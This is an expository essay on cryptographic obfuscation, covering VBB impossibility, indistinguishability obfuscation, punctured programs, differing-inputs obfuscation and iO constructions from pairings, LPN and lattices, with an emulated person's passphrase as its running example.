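Bitansky and colleagues also give a version in which somebody prepares z without knowing which program from the family the holder will get. In this version, z is an obfuscated program that contains the key of a pseudorandom function. It takes a program of m bits, runs it on the list, and applies the pseudorandom function to all the answers together to get a single bit. The holder learns this bit by submitting the obfuscated program they were given. A stranger knows all the answers but has neither the key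 nor a program short enough to submit. This auxiliary input is much less artificial, but the bit the holder gains is also less interesting, because it is a scrambled summary of answers the stranger could have collected too. It need not reveal anything about a diary or a passphrase.

The result also matters when there is no auxiliary input. The original VBB definition requires a simulator to exist for every attack, but nobody has to be able to find it. Bitansky and colleagues point out that somebody might then break an obfuscated program in practice without giving us a way to break the assumptions on which its security rests. A stricter definition requires one efficient simulator that works for every attack when given the attack's code. They prove that this is equivalent to security with auxiliary input, because an attack's code can contain any auxiliary input and can itself be supplied as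 auxiliary input. Families with high pseudo-entropy therefore can't meet the stricter definition either.

Both versions depend on assumptions. The first needs witness encryption, which follows from indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), and the second needs iO for certain pseudorandom functions. In 2014 there were only candidates for iO, but Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to build it from four well-founded assumptions. So evidence that iO, the weaker form of obfuscation, exists is also evidence that the stronger form fails for all these families. Goldwasser and Kalai also prove one result without any assumption, for programs that give out such unpredictable answers only to people who can solve an associated puzzle. The puzzles come from an NP-complete problem, which is one of the hardest problems whose solutions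 are easy to check.

### Does a mind's function have high pseudo-entropy?

Pseudo-entropy is a property of a family of programs, so the answer depends on which programs we compare the emulated person with. If the family consists of versions of her that differ only in their passphrase, it has essentially no pseudo-entropy. A fixed list of inputs is very unlikely to contain the passphrase, so an observer who knows everything else about her can predict all her answers on the list and easily tell them from random ones.

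If the diary varies as well, her answers to questions about it are hard to predict, but that isn't enough for the attack to work. Her answers on the list must also appear to contain more information than the obfuscated program has bits. Everything she remembers is stored in her code, so her memories can't supply more information than the code contains. She would need a way to produce endless random-looking answers from a short secret.

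She might have one if she had memorised a cipher's key and was willing to encrypt numbers by hand for anyone who asked. Her emulation might also have one without her knowing. Neurons are noisy, so an emulation needs random numbers. Suppose the programmers generated them by applying a pseudorandom function with a secret key to the conversation so far. Goldwasser and Kalai's argument about signatures then applies. If none of her possible replies to a given message has a probability above one half, each reply contributes at least one bit of min-entropy, and a list of t separate conversations contributes at least t bits. A long enough list exceeds any limit, so the family has high pseudo-entropy. If the random numbers are instead part of her input, as in the circuit described at the start, whoever runs her supplies them and this argument fails.

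So whether the result of Bitansky and colleagues applies to her could depend on how somebody programmed the noise. A designer who wanted to protect her would have a reason to take the random numbers from outside the program.

Ordinary thinking might also produce high pseudo-entropy without a cipher, because small differences in a brain's state could lead to quite different sentences. But the replies would have to look random to every efficient observer, including one who compared them with everything else she says. Nobody has proved that a human brain's replies would, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

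### Programs that can be hidden

Obfuscation does protect some programs. Functions that a stranger can learn completely by running them are a trivial case, because they have no secrets to protect. Point functions are more useful, and the opening section's method of storing f(passphrase), for some one-way function f, almost works for them.

This isn't quite VBB obfuscation, because a one-way function may still reveal part of its input. For example, if f is one-way, so is the function that maps (x, y) to (f(x), y), even though it reveals all of y. VBB obfuscation has to hide every bit of every passphrase, not just of almost all passphrases.

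Ran Canetti published a suitable function in 1997, four years before the impossibility theorem. According to Goldwasser and Kalai, it relies on a strong variant of the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which concerns the same kind of arithmetic as discrete logarithms. Hoeteck Wee gave another construction in 2005, using a one-way function so strong that any given efficient attack inverts it on only polynomially many of its exponentially many inputs. All these constructions satisfy a slightly weaker definition, in which the simulator may do worse than the attacker by up to 1/p(n), for any polynomial p fixed in advance. The impossibility theorem also covers this weaker definition, so point functions are still an exception to it.

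Suppose somebody replaced the part of the emulated person that recognises her passphrase with an obfuscated check. The rest of her code would be auxiliary input. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that any obfuscator for point functions also works with auxiliary input that does not depend on the secret. If somebody chose the passphrase at random and installed the check without leaving any other trace of the phrase, the rest of her code would not help the holder find it. But if she had learned the phrase by reading it, she would probably remember doing so, and that memory would reveal it.

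Auxiliary input that does depend on the secret is harder to handle. For instance, she might have used the same passphrase to lock a file, and the holder might have that file. Goldwasser and Kalai report that Canetti's construction can handle such information under its strong assumption, but they think it unlikely that Wee's can.

Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai (2004) went beyond password checks and showed how to obfuscate many access-control programs, which give different people access to different things, but their result depends on an idealised model.

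### Perfect obfuscation with outside help

Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai assume a *random oracle*, an imaginary public service that computes a truly random function. Anyone can submit an input, and everyone who submits the same input gets the same answer, but nobody has code for the function. Cryptographers use it as a stand-in for a good hash function, an ordinary public program whose outputs look random.

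A more powerful oracle makes perfect obfuscation easy. Barak and colleagues describe one that takes a circuit and some random bits and returns a long random string. Anyone can later submit the string with an input and receive the circuit's output. The string reveals nothing about the circuit, but only because the oracle keeps the code. This is like running the emulated person on somebody else's server, so whoever has the string is not a holder in our sense.

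*The Pseudorandom Oracle Model and Ideal Obfuscation* (Jain, Lin and colleagues, 2022) assumes much less. In its model, a user chooses the key of a pseudorandom function and gives it to an oracle, which returns a public handle that stands for the function without exposing the key. Unlike a random oracle, the function has short code, which the user can build into other cryptographic constructions. The paper obtains ideal obfuscation, which hides everything about a program except its input-output behavior, from this oracle and functional encryption. Functional encryption, in which a key reveals only one chosen function of the encrypted data, can rest on well-studied assumptions. With only a random oracle, ideal obfuscation is impossible under any assumptions.

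This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem. The attack runs D on the obfuscated version of C, but in this model the obfuscated version needs the oracle, and D is an ordinary program that can't call the oracle. Barak and colleagues show that the impossibility still holds with an oracle of limited size if the programs to be obfuscated can call it too. The combiner needs only one extra operation, which decrypts some bits, submits them to the oracle and encrypts the answer. In practice one would replace the oracle with a hash function, and D could run the hash function's code like any other code, so F and H would be vulnerable again.

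Jain and colleagues claim only a heuristic justification for believing that most natural security goals of ideal obfuscation can be achieved in reality. Hiding the emulated person's passphrase sounds like a natural goal, which is perhaps the best reason for optimism if one accepts the heuristic. But such heuristics are known to fail in some cases. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi constructed protocols that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any efficient function in its place. Those protocols were contrived too, but Barak later found failures in protocols that he and his colleagues call arguably natural.

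Jain and colleagues also suggest that simple hardware tokens could serve as the oracle. This might give the emulated person real protection, but part of what she needs to run would be sealed in a device that whoever runs her could not read or copy.

### One program and the alternatives to it

We can't use the VBB definition to determine whether this particular person's code can be hidden, because a simulator chosen for her alone could have her passphrase built in. VBB obfuscation can fail only for a collection of programs, and the attacker must not know beforehand which of them they have.

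A proof that an emulated person can't be hidden would therefore have to specify which other people, or which other memories, the holder considers possible. It would also need an attack that works on all of them, or at least a good share, and that a stranger can't match. Barak and colleagues have done this for H, and Bitansky and colleagues have done it for families with high pseudo-entropy when the holder has the right auxiliary input. Nobody has done it for emulated minds. A guarantee that she can be hidden would need the same kind of detail, including what else the holder might have, because no method protects every program.

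## What does indistinguishability obfuscation guarantee?

VBB obfuscation compares having a program's code with having black-box access to it. Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker standard, which compares programs with one another. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* (iO) requires that if two programs have the same size and the same function, nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart. The obfuscator O must still preserve the function and may increase the size only polynomially, but the definition no longer involves a simulator. For every efficient procedure A there must be a negligible function α such that, for any two circuits C₁ and C₂ that have size k and compute the same function,

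|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ α(k).

For example, C₁ might compute x² − 1 by squaring x and subtracting 1, while C₂ multiplies x − 1 by x + 1 and has a few idle gates to make the sizes equal. Someone who has both circuits and receives an obfuscated version of one can only guess which one it came from.

Obfuscation of this kind removes everything in the code that has no effect on the outputs. A credit card number in a comment disappears, because the program would do the same thing with a comment of equal length that didn't contain the number. So does a watermark, such as a serial number that a software company might hide in each customer's copy without changing what the program does. Barak and colleagues prove that iO would remove these marks, because an obfuscated marked copy looks like an obfuscated unmarked copy of the same size.

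The impossibility proof for VBB obfuscation doesn't apply to iO. The attack distinguished the program F from the program G, but F outputs b on input a and G does not. They have different functions, so iO guarantees nothing about them. The programs H, whose source code anyone can recover from any program with the same function, don't contradict iO either. The holder would recover the same source code from any two equal-sized programs with H's function, so recovering it doesn't help the holder tell which of the two was obfuscated.

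### An obfuscator that gives away the password

iO is easy to achieve if the obfuscator has unlimited time. Barak and colleagues describe an obfuscator that goes through all circuits of the same size as C in dictionary order and outputs the first one that computes C's function. If C₁ and C₂ have the same size and function, the output is identical for both, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power can't tell which one was obfuscated. This method satisfies the definition perfectly, but it takes exponential time.

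The guarantee may also protect very little. A check for the four-bit password 1011 can be computed as "x₁ AND NOT x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄". An obfuscator that looked for the smallest equivalent circuit would output something like this, and anybody could read off the password. Goldwasser and Rothblum note in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* that for some functions, a small equivalent circuit reveals a great deal of information.

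They also give an example in which the obfuscator is fast. An *ordered binary decision diagram* is a simple program that reads its input bits in a fixed order, each at most once, and branches on each bit. Every function has exactly one smallest diagram, which can be computed quickly from any other diagram for the same function. An obfuscator that outputs the smallest diagram therefore achieves perfect iO within this class of programs. It can still reveal secrets, because the smallest diagram for a password check is a single path that spells out the password.

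Any diagram that checks the password reveals it, whichever obfuscator produced it, because anyone can shrink the diagram and read the password from the result. An obfuscator can keep the password secret only if it can output a kind of program that can hide it.

### No other obfuscator does better

Goldwasser and Rothblum made this precise in 2007 by defining *best-possible obfuscation*, which requires an obfuscated program to leak no more than any other program of the same size and function. For every efficient procedure L that extracts information from the obfuscated program O(C₁), there must be an efficient procedure S that extracts the same information from the unobfuscated program C₂, whenever C₂ has the same size and function as C₁. "The same information" means that nobody can distinguish L's output from S's.

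Every efficient iO achieves this. To prove it, let S run O on C₂ and then run L on the result. Since nobody can distinguish O(C₁) from O(C₂), nobody can distinguish L's outputs in the two cases. The owner of C₂ learns nothing new from O(C₂), because they could have produced it themselves, and O(C₁) looks just like O(C₂).

The proof requires O to be efficient because S has to run it. The proof fails for the obfuscator that searches in dictionary order, since someone with C₂ may have no quick way to find the first equivalent circuit, and that circuit might reveal something C₂ hides. Goldwasser and Rothblum knew of no best-possible obfuscator for general circuits, even one with unlimited running time.

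So far the comparison covers only programs of equal size, but a rival obfuscator might hide more by producing larger ones. Suppose a rival O′ turns every circuit of size k into one of size q(k), for some polynomial q. Before applying O to a circuit C of size k, Barak and colleagues pad it with idle gates until it has size q(k), and call the result Pad(C). Pad(C) and O′(C) then have the same size and function, so O(Pad(C)) is indistinguishable from O(O′(C)). Anyone who holds O′(C) could compute O(O′(C)), so O(Pad(C)) reveals no more than O′(C) does.

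This already protects some passwords. Canetti's method, described above, obfuscates password checks under a strong assumption. If that assumption holds, we can take a check that contains the password in plain text, pad it with enough idle gates and apply any efficient iO. The result hides the password as well as Canetti's method does, and nobody has to run his method or even know about it. With enough padding, iO matches every efficient obfuscator, including those not yet invented, although we may not know how much padding is enough.

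### Hiding a key in a public program

The best-possible guarantee is relative and doesn't show that any particular secret is safe. In 2013 Amit Sahai and Brent Waters, in *How to Use Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, introduced *punctured programs*, a technique for proving that a particular secret is safe. They used it, among other things, to turn an ordinary cipher into public-key encryption by publishing an obfuscated encryption program, as Diffie and Hellman had hoped to do. This conversion fails for the contrived ciphers of Barak and colleagues, so the choice of cipher matters.

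Sahai and Waters start from a cipher much like the one inside the program D for circuits. It encrypts a bit m as a random string t together with PRF(K, t) ⊕ m, where PRF is a pseudorandom function and K is the secret key. The operation ⊕ flips m if the mask PRF(K, t) is 1.

It would not be safe to publish a program that encrypts with any t the user chooses. An eavesdropper who intercepted a message could enter its t, encrypt a 0 and read off the mask. So the program takes a short random seed r and computes t from it with a *pseudorandom generator* PRG, which stretches a random string into a longer one that no efficient observer can tell from random. Cryptographers can build such a generator from any one-way function. Let the seeds have 128 bits and the stretched strings 256. The program is

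P(m, r) = (t, PRF(K, t) ⊕ m), where t = PRG(r),

and the public key is O(P). An eavesdropper who sees t would have to find its seed to get the mask from the program, and the generator makes that infeasible. But P also contains K, and we still have to show that O doesn't leak it.

The proof uses a *punctured key*, a version of K that gives the right value of PRF(K, t) for every t except one, t\*. The value at t\* looks random even to somebody who has the punctured key. The standard construction of pseudorandom functions makes this possible. It puts K at the root of a binary tree and uses a generator to stretch the value at each node into two values, one for each child. The bits of the input give a path from the root, with 0 for left and 1 for right, and the value at the end of the path determines the output.

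Puncturing the key at 101 in a three-level tree deletes the values along the path to 101, including the root, and keeps those at the nodes 0, 11 and 100, which branch off the path. These three values are enough to compute the output for the other seven inputs, but not for 101. For a 256-bit t\*, the punctured key contains 256 such values, which take up 4 kilobytes at 128 bits each.

Suppose an eavesdropper has O(P) and the encrypted message (t\*, PRF(K, t\*) ⊕ m), and wants to learn m. We change what the eavesdropper sees in three steps and check that they can't detect any of the changes.

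1. Replace t\*, which came from a seed, with a truly random 256-bit string. The eavesdropper can't notice, because the generator's outputs look random and the seed appears nowhere else.
2. Replace K inside P with the key punctured at t\*. There are only 2^128 seeds for 2^256 strings, so the chance that any seed leads to the random t\* is at most 2^−128. Unless that happens, P never needs the value at t\*, and its function stays the same. If we pad both versions to the same size, iO guarantees that the eavesdropper can't notice.
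3. Replace PRF(K, t\*) in the message with a coin toss. The eavesdropper can't notice, because the value looks random even to someone who has the punctured key.

The message now consists of random bits unrelated to m, so the eavesdropper can only guess. Since they couldn't notice any of the changes, they could only guess before the changes too.

Nobody publishes a punctured program. The program in use contains all of K. If t\* comes from a seed, puncturing K at t\* would change what the program computes, so iO alone would not protect m. The generator closes this gap by preventing the eavesdropper from telling whether t\* has a seed, and therefore whether the two programs differ on any input.

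### What iO gives without one-way functions

iO alone is enough to build the witness encryption described earlier, which locks a bit b with a puzzle. The encryptor obfuscates a program that outputs b if its input solves the puzzle and an error message otherwise. If the puzzle has no solution, the program outputs the error message on every input, whatever b is. The programs for b = 0 and b = 1 then compute the same function, so iO hides b.

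iO does not imply that any problem is hard. If P equalled NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check would be quick to solve. One-way functions would not exist, but efficient iO would, because an obfuscator could quickly replace any circuit with the first equivalent one in dictionary order. This obfuscator would not protect passwords, because anyone with the password-checking program could quickly compute an input that it accepts.

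Komargodski, Moran and colleagues show in *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation* that iO does give one-way functions if NP problems are hard in the worst case. Let Z be a circuit that always outputs 0, and let f(r) be the code that O produces from Z using coin tosses r. Anyone who could invert f could work out whether any input makes another circuit C of the same size output 1. They would obfuscate C and use the inverter to look for coin tosses that produce the same code from Z.

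If C never outputs 1, it computes the same function as Z, so O(C) and O(Z) are indistinguishable to the inverter, and it succeeds about equally often on both. If C outputs 1 on some input, the inverter always fails, because O preserves the function and so no coin tosses can produce O(C) from Z. Measuring the inverter's success rate would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, and with it every problem in NP.

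This short proof assumes that O never changes a program's function. Komargodski and colleagues extend it to obfuscators that err with negligible probability by obfuscating twice. They assume only that there is an NP problem that every efficient randomised algorithm fails to solve at all but finitely many input lengths. This is weaker than assuming that one-way functions exist, since those must be hard to invert on almost all random inputs. Ilango and Lombardi have since pursued the more general idea that obfuscation can turn worst-case hardness into the average-case hardness that cryptography needs.

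An efficient iO probably can't resist an attacker with unlimited computing time, although the slow search in dictionary order can. Let Z be a circuit that always outputs 0, and suppose that O(C) and O(Z) produced each possible output with exactly the same probability whenever C and Z had the same function. Then for any C that never outputs 1, some coin tosses for C and for Z would produce the same code. Those coin tosses would be a short, easily checked proof that C never outputs 1, and most complexity theorists doubt that every such circuit has a short proof. Goldwasser and Rothblum show that even if O allowed small differences in the probabilities, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems built on P and NP, would collapse to its second level, which is also considered unlikely.

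### Programs that differ where nobody can look

A password check and a program that rejects everything differ on one input, so the definition of iO doesn't cover them. But if nobody can find that input, it seems that nobody should be able to tell the obfuscated programs apart. Barak and colleagues therefore proposed *differing-inputs obfuscation*, which roughly requires that anyone who can distinguish the obfuscated versions of two programs can also efficiently find an input on which the programs differ.

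*On Extractability Obfuscation* (Boyle, Chung and Pass, 2014) proves that every iO for circuits already meets this requirement for programs that differ on only polynomially many inputs. Suppose a password check stores f(a) instead of the password a, which is a random 128-bit string, and f is a one-way function that never gives the same value for two inputs. If f(x) = f(a), the check outputs a secret message, which its code contains in plain text. Otherwise it outputs zeros. Let Z be a program of the same size that always outputs zeros. The two programs differ only on input a, and even someone with the code of both can't find a without inverting f. The theorem then implies that nobody can distinguish the obfuscated check from the obfuscated Z, which contains no message.

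To prove this, suppose some attacker can distinguish obfuscated Z from the obfuscated check. We can then use the attacker to find a by binary search. We build a program M that behaves like Z on inputs starting with 0 and like the check on inputs starting with 1. If a starts with 0, M never responds to a, so it has the same function as Z. If a starts with 1, M has the same function as the check. By iO, the attacker can't distinguish obfuscated M from whichever obfuscated program has the same function, so it must be able to distinguish M from the other one. We run the attacker many times on obfuscated copies of all three programs to see whether it can distinguish M from Z or from the check, which gives us the first bit of a. Repeating this for each bit recovers a in 128 rounds, which contradicts the assumption that f is one-way.

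The theorem does not apply directly to a check that stores a, because anyone can read a from its code. But this check computes the same function as the one that stores f(a), so if we pad them to the same size, their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable too. We can therefore obfuscate the check that stores a and still rely on f, even though that check doesn't use f.

With several passwords, each half of the inputs may account for only part of the attacker's success, and after enough halvings the remaining part could be too small to measure. Boyle and colleagues address this by also counting the differing inputs. When the attacker's success splits between the two halves, so do these inputs, so at least one half has nearly as much success per differing input as before. If the attacker starts with an advantage of ε and there are d differing inputs, some sequence of halvings therefore leads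 to a single input with an advantage of about ε/d. We can measure that advantage if d is polynomial. If d is 2^100, the attacker's advantage might be the sum of 2^100 contributions that are each far too small to detect, and the search can't tell which half to pursue.

### Doubts about the general form

Differing-inputs obfuscation for all programs would also have to work when the programs differ on exponentially many inputs, and there are good reasons to doubt that it can. In *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption*, Garg, Gentry and colleagues consider two programs that take a message and a digital signature. One outputs 1 if the signature is valid and 0 otherwise, and the other always outputs 0. They differ on every validly signed message, but nobody can find such a message and signature without forging the signature.

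The attacker also gets, as auxiliary input, an obfuscated helper program that contains the signing key. The helper takes any program up to a certain size, computes a short hash of its code, signs the hash, runs the program on the hash and signature, and outputs the resulting bit. If the attacker submits the obfuscated program they were given, they learn from the output which of the two it is. This is much like running D on C, but the attacker doesn't seem to learn any valid signature. Each new program they submit gets a new hash and signature, and the output reveals at most one bit about that signature.

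So either nobody can obfuscate the helper well enough to keep every valid signature secret, or general differing-inputs obfuscation with auxiliary input doesn't exist. Garg and colleagues do not claim to know which is true. They point out that extracting a signature from a particular obfuscated helper would refute its security, but that they knew of no way to do this. That seems a fair reason to give up the general claim, at least until somebody finds such an attack.

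Boyle and Pass note in *Limits of Extractability Assumptions with Distributional Auxiliary Input* that most applications of assumptions of this kind need them to hold against attackers with auxiliary input, so a version limited to attackers without it would not suffice for those applications. In *New Negative Results on Differing-Inputs Obfuscation*, Bellare, Stepanovs and Waters (2016) replaced the conjecture about the helper with the more standard assumption that some one-way functions withstand even attackers whose running time grows like 2^(n^c), for some constant c above 0. Under that assumption, differing-inputs obfuscation of Turing machines with comparable security is impossible.

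None of this affects the theorem about polynomially many differing inputs. Garg and colleagues think many particular uses of differing-inputs obfuscation remain plausible, since the attacker is unlikely to have anything like the helper. But each use would then need its own assumption and an argument for believing it.

### When a secret is safe

Suppose a program C contains a secret, and there is another program C′ with the same size and function from which no efficient attacker can work out the secret. Then O(C) hides it. An attacker who could extract the secret from O(C) could also extract it from O(C′), and therefore from C′, since anyone who has C′ can produce O(C′). C′ only has to exist, and whoever obfuscates C doesn't need to know it. If every program with C's function reveals the secret, as with the programs H, then neither iO nor any other obfuscator can hide it.

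If we don't know of a suitable C′, there may still be an indirect proof like the one for public-key encryption. Such a proof changes what the attacker sees in small steps until the secret is gone. Each step either replaces a program with another of the same size and function, or makes some other change that the attacker can't detect under a separate assumption, such as the security of a pseudorandom generator. The proof has to account for everything the attacker has, including any encrypted messages or auxiliary input. If we have neither, iO still leaks as little as any program of that size could, but we don't know how much that is.

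In the passphrase example, C′ could be the edited version of the emulated person, which stores only f(passphrase). If C′ had the same function as the original, then obfuscating her unedited code, with enough padding, would protect the passphrase at least as well as the edit does. But to have the same function, the edited version would have to give the same reply as the original in every possible conversation, including one in which somebody asks her whether the passphrase contains a 7.

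## Can such obfuscation be built, and what does it rest on?

None of this helps the emulated person unless somebody can build efficient iO. Heuristic methods have a poor record. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2022) reports that a 2021 contest drew 97 programs obfuscated by such methods, and attackers broke all of them before the contest ended.

Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and four colleagues published the first mathematical candidate in 2013. It relied on *multilinear maps*, which were also new. A multilinear map lets anyone add and multiply encoded numbers without seeing the numbers themselves, and check at the end whether the result is zero. The obfuscator encodes the numbers that describe a program, and the holder does the program's arithmetic on the encodings. The final check should give the holder only the output.

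The zero check often revealed more than whether a value was zero. Encodings in the candidate maps contain small random errors, and a successful check returns a number that depends on those errors. In many constructions, an attacker who collected enough of these numbers could recover the secrets behind the encodings. Jain and colleagues describe cycles of attacks and repairs that steadily lowered confidence. Most of the constructions were conjectured to be secure as a whole, with no simpler assumption behind them. Others relied on assumptions invented for the purpose.

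Researchers then tried to use fewer multiplications. They eventually needed products of only three encoded numbers, but attackers had already broken the available maps for three. For products of two, cryptographers had *pairings* on elliptic curves, which they had used for years. Several attempts to get from three to two relied on new kinds of pseudorandom generator, and attackers broke some of those too. In 2020 Jain and colleagues got to two without any new assumption.

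### Four assumptions

Their construction needs four assumptions, each of which states that no efficient observer can tell certain structured data from random data.

The first concerns pairings. As in Diffie and Hellman's proposal, you hide a number x by publishing g^x. Anyone can combine g^3 and g^5 into g^8, which adds the hidden numbers. A pairing multiplies them, turning g^3 and g^5 into h^15, but h belongs to a second group whose elements can't go through the pairing again. So people can add hidden numbers as often as they like but multiply them only once. In 2004, Boneh, Boyen and Shacham introduced the *decisional linear assumption*, which is that someone who sees g^x, g^y, g^(xr) and g^(ys) for random x, y, r and s can't tell g^(r+s) from g^z for a random z.

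The second assumption, *learning with errors* (LWE), concerns linear equations with slightly wrong answers. Suppose we calculate modulo 97 and the secret is the pair (12, 45). Multiplying the secret numbers by 3 and 7 and adding the results gives 36 + 315 = 351, or 60 modulo 97. We publish 3, 7 and the answer 61, which is off by one. Two exact equations would usually be enough to find the secret. With hundreds of secret numbers and small errors in the answers, all known methods take far too long. The assumption is that the answers look random. Many FHE schemes rely on LWE.

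*Learning parity with noise* (LPN) also concerns linear equations, but most of the answers are exact and a few are completely wrong. With ℓ secret numbers, the fraction of wrong answers is 1/ℓ^δ for some constant δ between 0 and 1. If ℓ is 10,000 and δ is ½, one answer in a hundred is wrong. An attacker who solves 10,000 randomly chosen equations finds the secret numbers only if all the answers are correct, which has a probability of 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10^−44. Known attacks are faster, but still take on the order of 2^100 steps or more at this size. The problem goes back to work on error-correcting codes in the 1950s, and researchers have made very little progress on it since.

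The fourth assumption is that there is a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits, no matter how long the seed is. One candidate computes every output bit as x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₄x₅, with a different choice of five seed bits each time. The output must also be longer than the seed by a polynomial factor, so a seed of 10,000 bits might produce 100,000.

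In a second paper, from 2022, the same three cryptographers removed the need for LWE, leaving three assumptions. Hsieh, Jain and Lin (2025) write in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* that a sparse version of LPN can also replace the simple generator.

Cryptographers had proposed all of these assumptions for other purposes, such as public-key encryption, and had tried to break them for years before anyone used them for obfuscation. That history is much better evidence of security than the multilinear maps had. But the proof needs all the assumptions, so it would fail if any one of them were false.

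### From a table of outputs to an obfuscator

The complete table of a program's outputs would be a perfect iO if it were not exponentially long. Jain and colleagues start with a much more modest goal, an obfuscated program slightly smaller than the table. For a program with n input bits, its size should be about 2^(n(1−ε)), for some small ε above 0, times a polynomial in the original program's size. With n = 40 and ε = 0.1, the main factor would be 2^36 instead of 2^40, or 16 times smaller. The obfuscator may take as long as writing out the table would. Cryptographers call this *exponentially efficient iO*, or xiO.

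This small saving is enough to reach full iO because one can apply it repeatedly. Earlier work had shown how to get from xiO to functional encryption, in which each key reveals one function of the encrypted data, and from there to full iO. A compressed table resembles functional encryption in that it hides the program but lets anyone read its outputs.

The last of these steps works like a walk down a tree. The obfuscated program consists of one encrypted message and a series of keys, one for each input bit plus a final one. The encrypted message contains the program and an empty string. The first key turns it into two new encrypted messages, one containing the program and the string 0, the other containing the program and the string 1. To get the output for the input 101, the holder keeps the message for 1, applies the second key to get messages for 10 and 11, and keeps the one for 10. The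 third key then gives them a message for 101, and the final key reveals the program's output on 101. The holder can follow any path through the tree without ever seeing the program itself.

Each key therefore has to run the next level's encryption procedure as part of its own function. This is possible only if encrypting takes much less work than computing the key's function. Otherwise each level would be larger than the one below it by some factor, and the total size would grow exponentially.

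The tree is also why the assumptions must be unusually strong. The proof that nobody can distinguish the obfuscated versions of C₁ and C₂ replaces C₁ with C₂ one input at a time. This takes about 2^n replacements, and the attacker might gain a little from each. If these gains were merely negligible, they could add up to certainty. Jain and colleagues therefore assume *subexponential hardness*, which means that no efficient attacker does better than guessing by more than 2^(−λ^ε), where λ is the length of the key and ε is some constant above 0.

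One can then choose λ large enough to make up for the number of replacements. If ε were ½, keeping the attacker's gain from each replacement below 2^(−2n) would require a λ of about 16,000 for a program with n = 64 input bits, and about 2.6 million for one that reads a 100-character message (800 bits). Assuming only ordinary hardness, Jain and colleagues obtain functional encryption but not iO.

### Working with one multiplication

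The remaining step is to build the compressed table. General programs are too complicated to compress this way directly, so Jain and colleagues replace the program with one that outputs a scrambled encoding of each answer. The encoding reveals the answer to anyone and nothing else, and each of its bits depends on only a few bits of what goes into it. The encodings need fresh random numbers for each of the 2^n inputs. Storing them all would take more room than the table, so the construction stores a shorter seed and expands it with the simple generator.

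The seed has to stay hidden, and the pairing allows only one multiplication of hidden numbers. The candidate generator above multiplies only two seed bits, but each ⊕ also introduces a product in ordinary arithmetic, where x ⊕ y is x + y − 2xy. Computing the generator's output therefore takes products of up to five hidden bits.

Jain and colleagues solve this with LPN. They publish a random matrix A together with b = sA + e + σ, where σ is the seed, s is a secret vector, and e is mostly zeros. Under the LPN assumption, b looks random, so it reveals nothing about σ. Anyone who knows s can subtract sA from b to get σ + e, the seed with a few wrong entries. Running the generator on σ + e gives mostly correct output, because each output bit depends on only a few entries.

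The subtraction turns a product of five seed bits into products of up to five entries of s. The obfuscator can prepare for this by hiding a list of all products of up to three entries of s. Any product of five entries is then a product of two numbers from the list, so one multiplication is enough. If s has ℓ entries, the list has about ℓ³, which adds little when the seed is much longer than ℓ³.

The output still contains a few errors, but the obfuscator has the seed and can calculate the corrections. Nearly all of them are zero, so a table of them can be stored compactly. For example, a 100-by-100 table with only three non-zero entries is the product of a 100-by-3 table and a 3-by-100 table. The obfuscator can therefore hide the 600 numbers in the two smaller tables instead of all 10,000, and the holder can rebuild each correction by multiplying pairs of hidden numbers and adding the results.

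So the obfuscator publishes A and b and puts the short secret lists into the pairing. The holder then gets the generator's whole output without learning the seed. That output is longer than everything the obfuscator had to hide, and the rest of the construction needs this small saving.

### What a quantum computer would do

Pairings protect a number x only as long as nobody can recover it from g^x, a task called the discrete logarithm problem. Peter Shor found an efficient quantum algorithm for this problem in 1994. Nobody has a quantum computer large enough to run it on groups of the size used in practice, but someone who had one could read the hidden numbers and, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, break their construction in polynomial time. LWE, LPN and the simple generator are all believed to resist quantum attacks, so the pairing is the only weak part.

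This is already a problem for a mind, even though the machine doesn't exist yet. Messages lose much of their value after a few decades, but the emulated person might still be running then, with the same diary in her memory. Whoever holds her obfuscated code could keep a copy until the machine is built, and nobody could replace that copy with a better protected one.

Jain and colleagues also note that known constructions obfuscate only classical circuits, apart from some results in restricted models. If emulating a brain required a quantum computer, none of those constructions would apply.

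### Lattice candidates

The obvious way to avoid pairings is to rely on LWE alone. LWE is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and no efficient quantum algorithm for it is known. It already provides most of what is needed. The obfuscator encrypts the program with FHE, and the holder computes an encrypted table of the program's outputs. The holder must then be able to decrypt the table but not the program, so the obfuscator adds a *hint*, which is shorter than the table and decrypts only the outputs.

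Since ordinary LWE does not cover attackers who have such a hint, each proposal needs a new assumption that the hint is harmless. Hsieh and colleagues reviewed four of these assumptions. Earlier papers had reported an attack on one of them, subspace flooding, and counterexamples to two others. Hsieh and colleagues added counterexamples to the fourth, *private-coin evasive LWE*, in the form researchers had recently used for a restricted kind of obfuscation.

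Evasive LWE concerns hints that convert one set of LWE equations into another. Let B and P be matrices, and let the hint K be a matrix of small numbers with BK = P. Someone who has sB with small errors can multiply it by K to get sP with somewhat larger errors. The assumption is roughly that K has no other use to an attacker. If sB and sP, each with independent errors, look random together, then sB with its errors should still look random to someone who also has K. "Private-coin" means that the attacker doesn't see the random choices used to generate P.

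But multiplying by K also multiplies the errors in sB. If the attacker can work out the exact answer, subtracting it from the actual result leaves a number that depends on those errors and may have a recognisable pattern. The new counterexamples use such patterns, as did many of the attacks on multilinear maps.

A counterexample shows that an assumption is false in general, but a particular construction may avoid the bad case. Some schemes that relied on evasive LWE may therefore still be secure, though they no longer have the proof that was the reason for trusting them.

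Hsieh and colleagues propose a replacement, *circular security with random opening*. Their hints are random numbers that would produce certain encryptions of zero. Anyone who repeats the encryption with a hint gets exactly the encrypted value they already had, so there is no leftover error to study. Each hint on its own is a random matrix of small numbers, without the structure that earlier attacks exploited. An attack would have to combine the hints with the LWE equations in some less obvious way, and Hsieh and colleagues don't know how current methods could do this.

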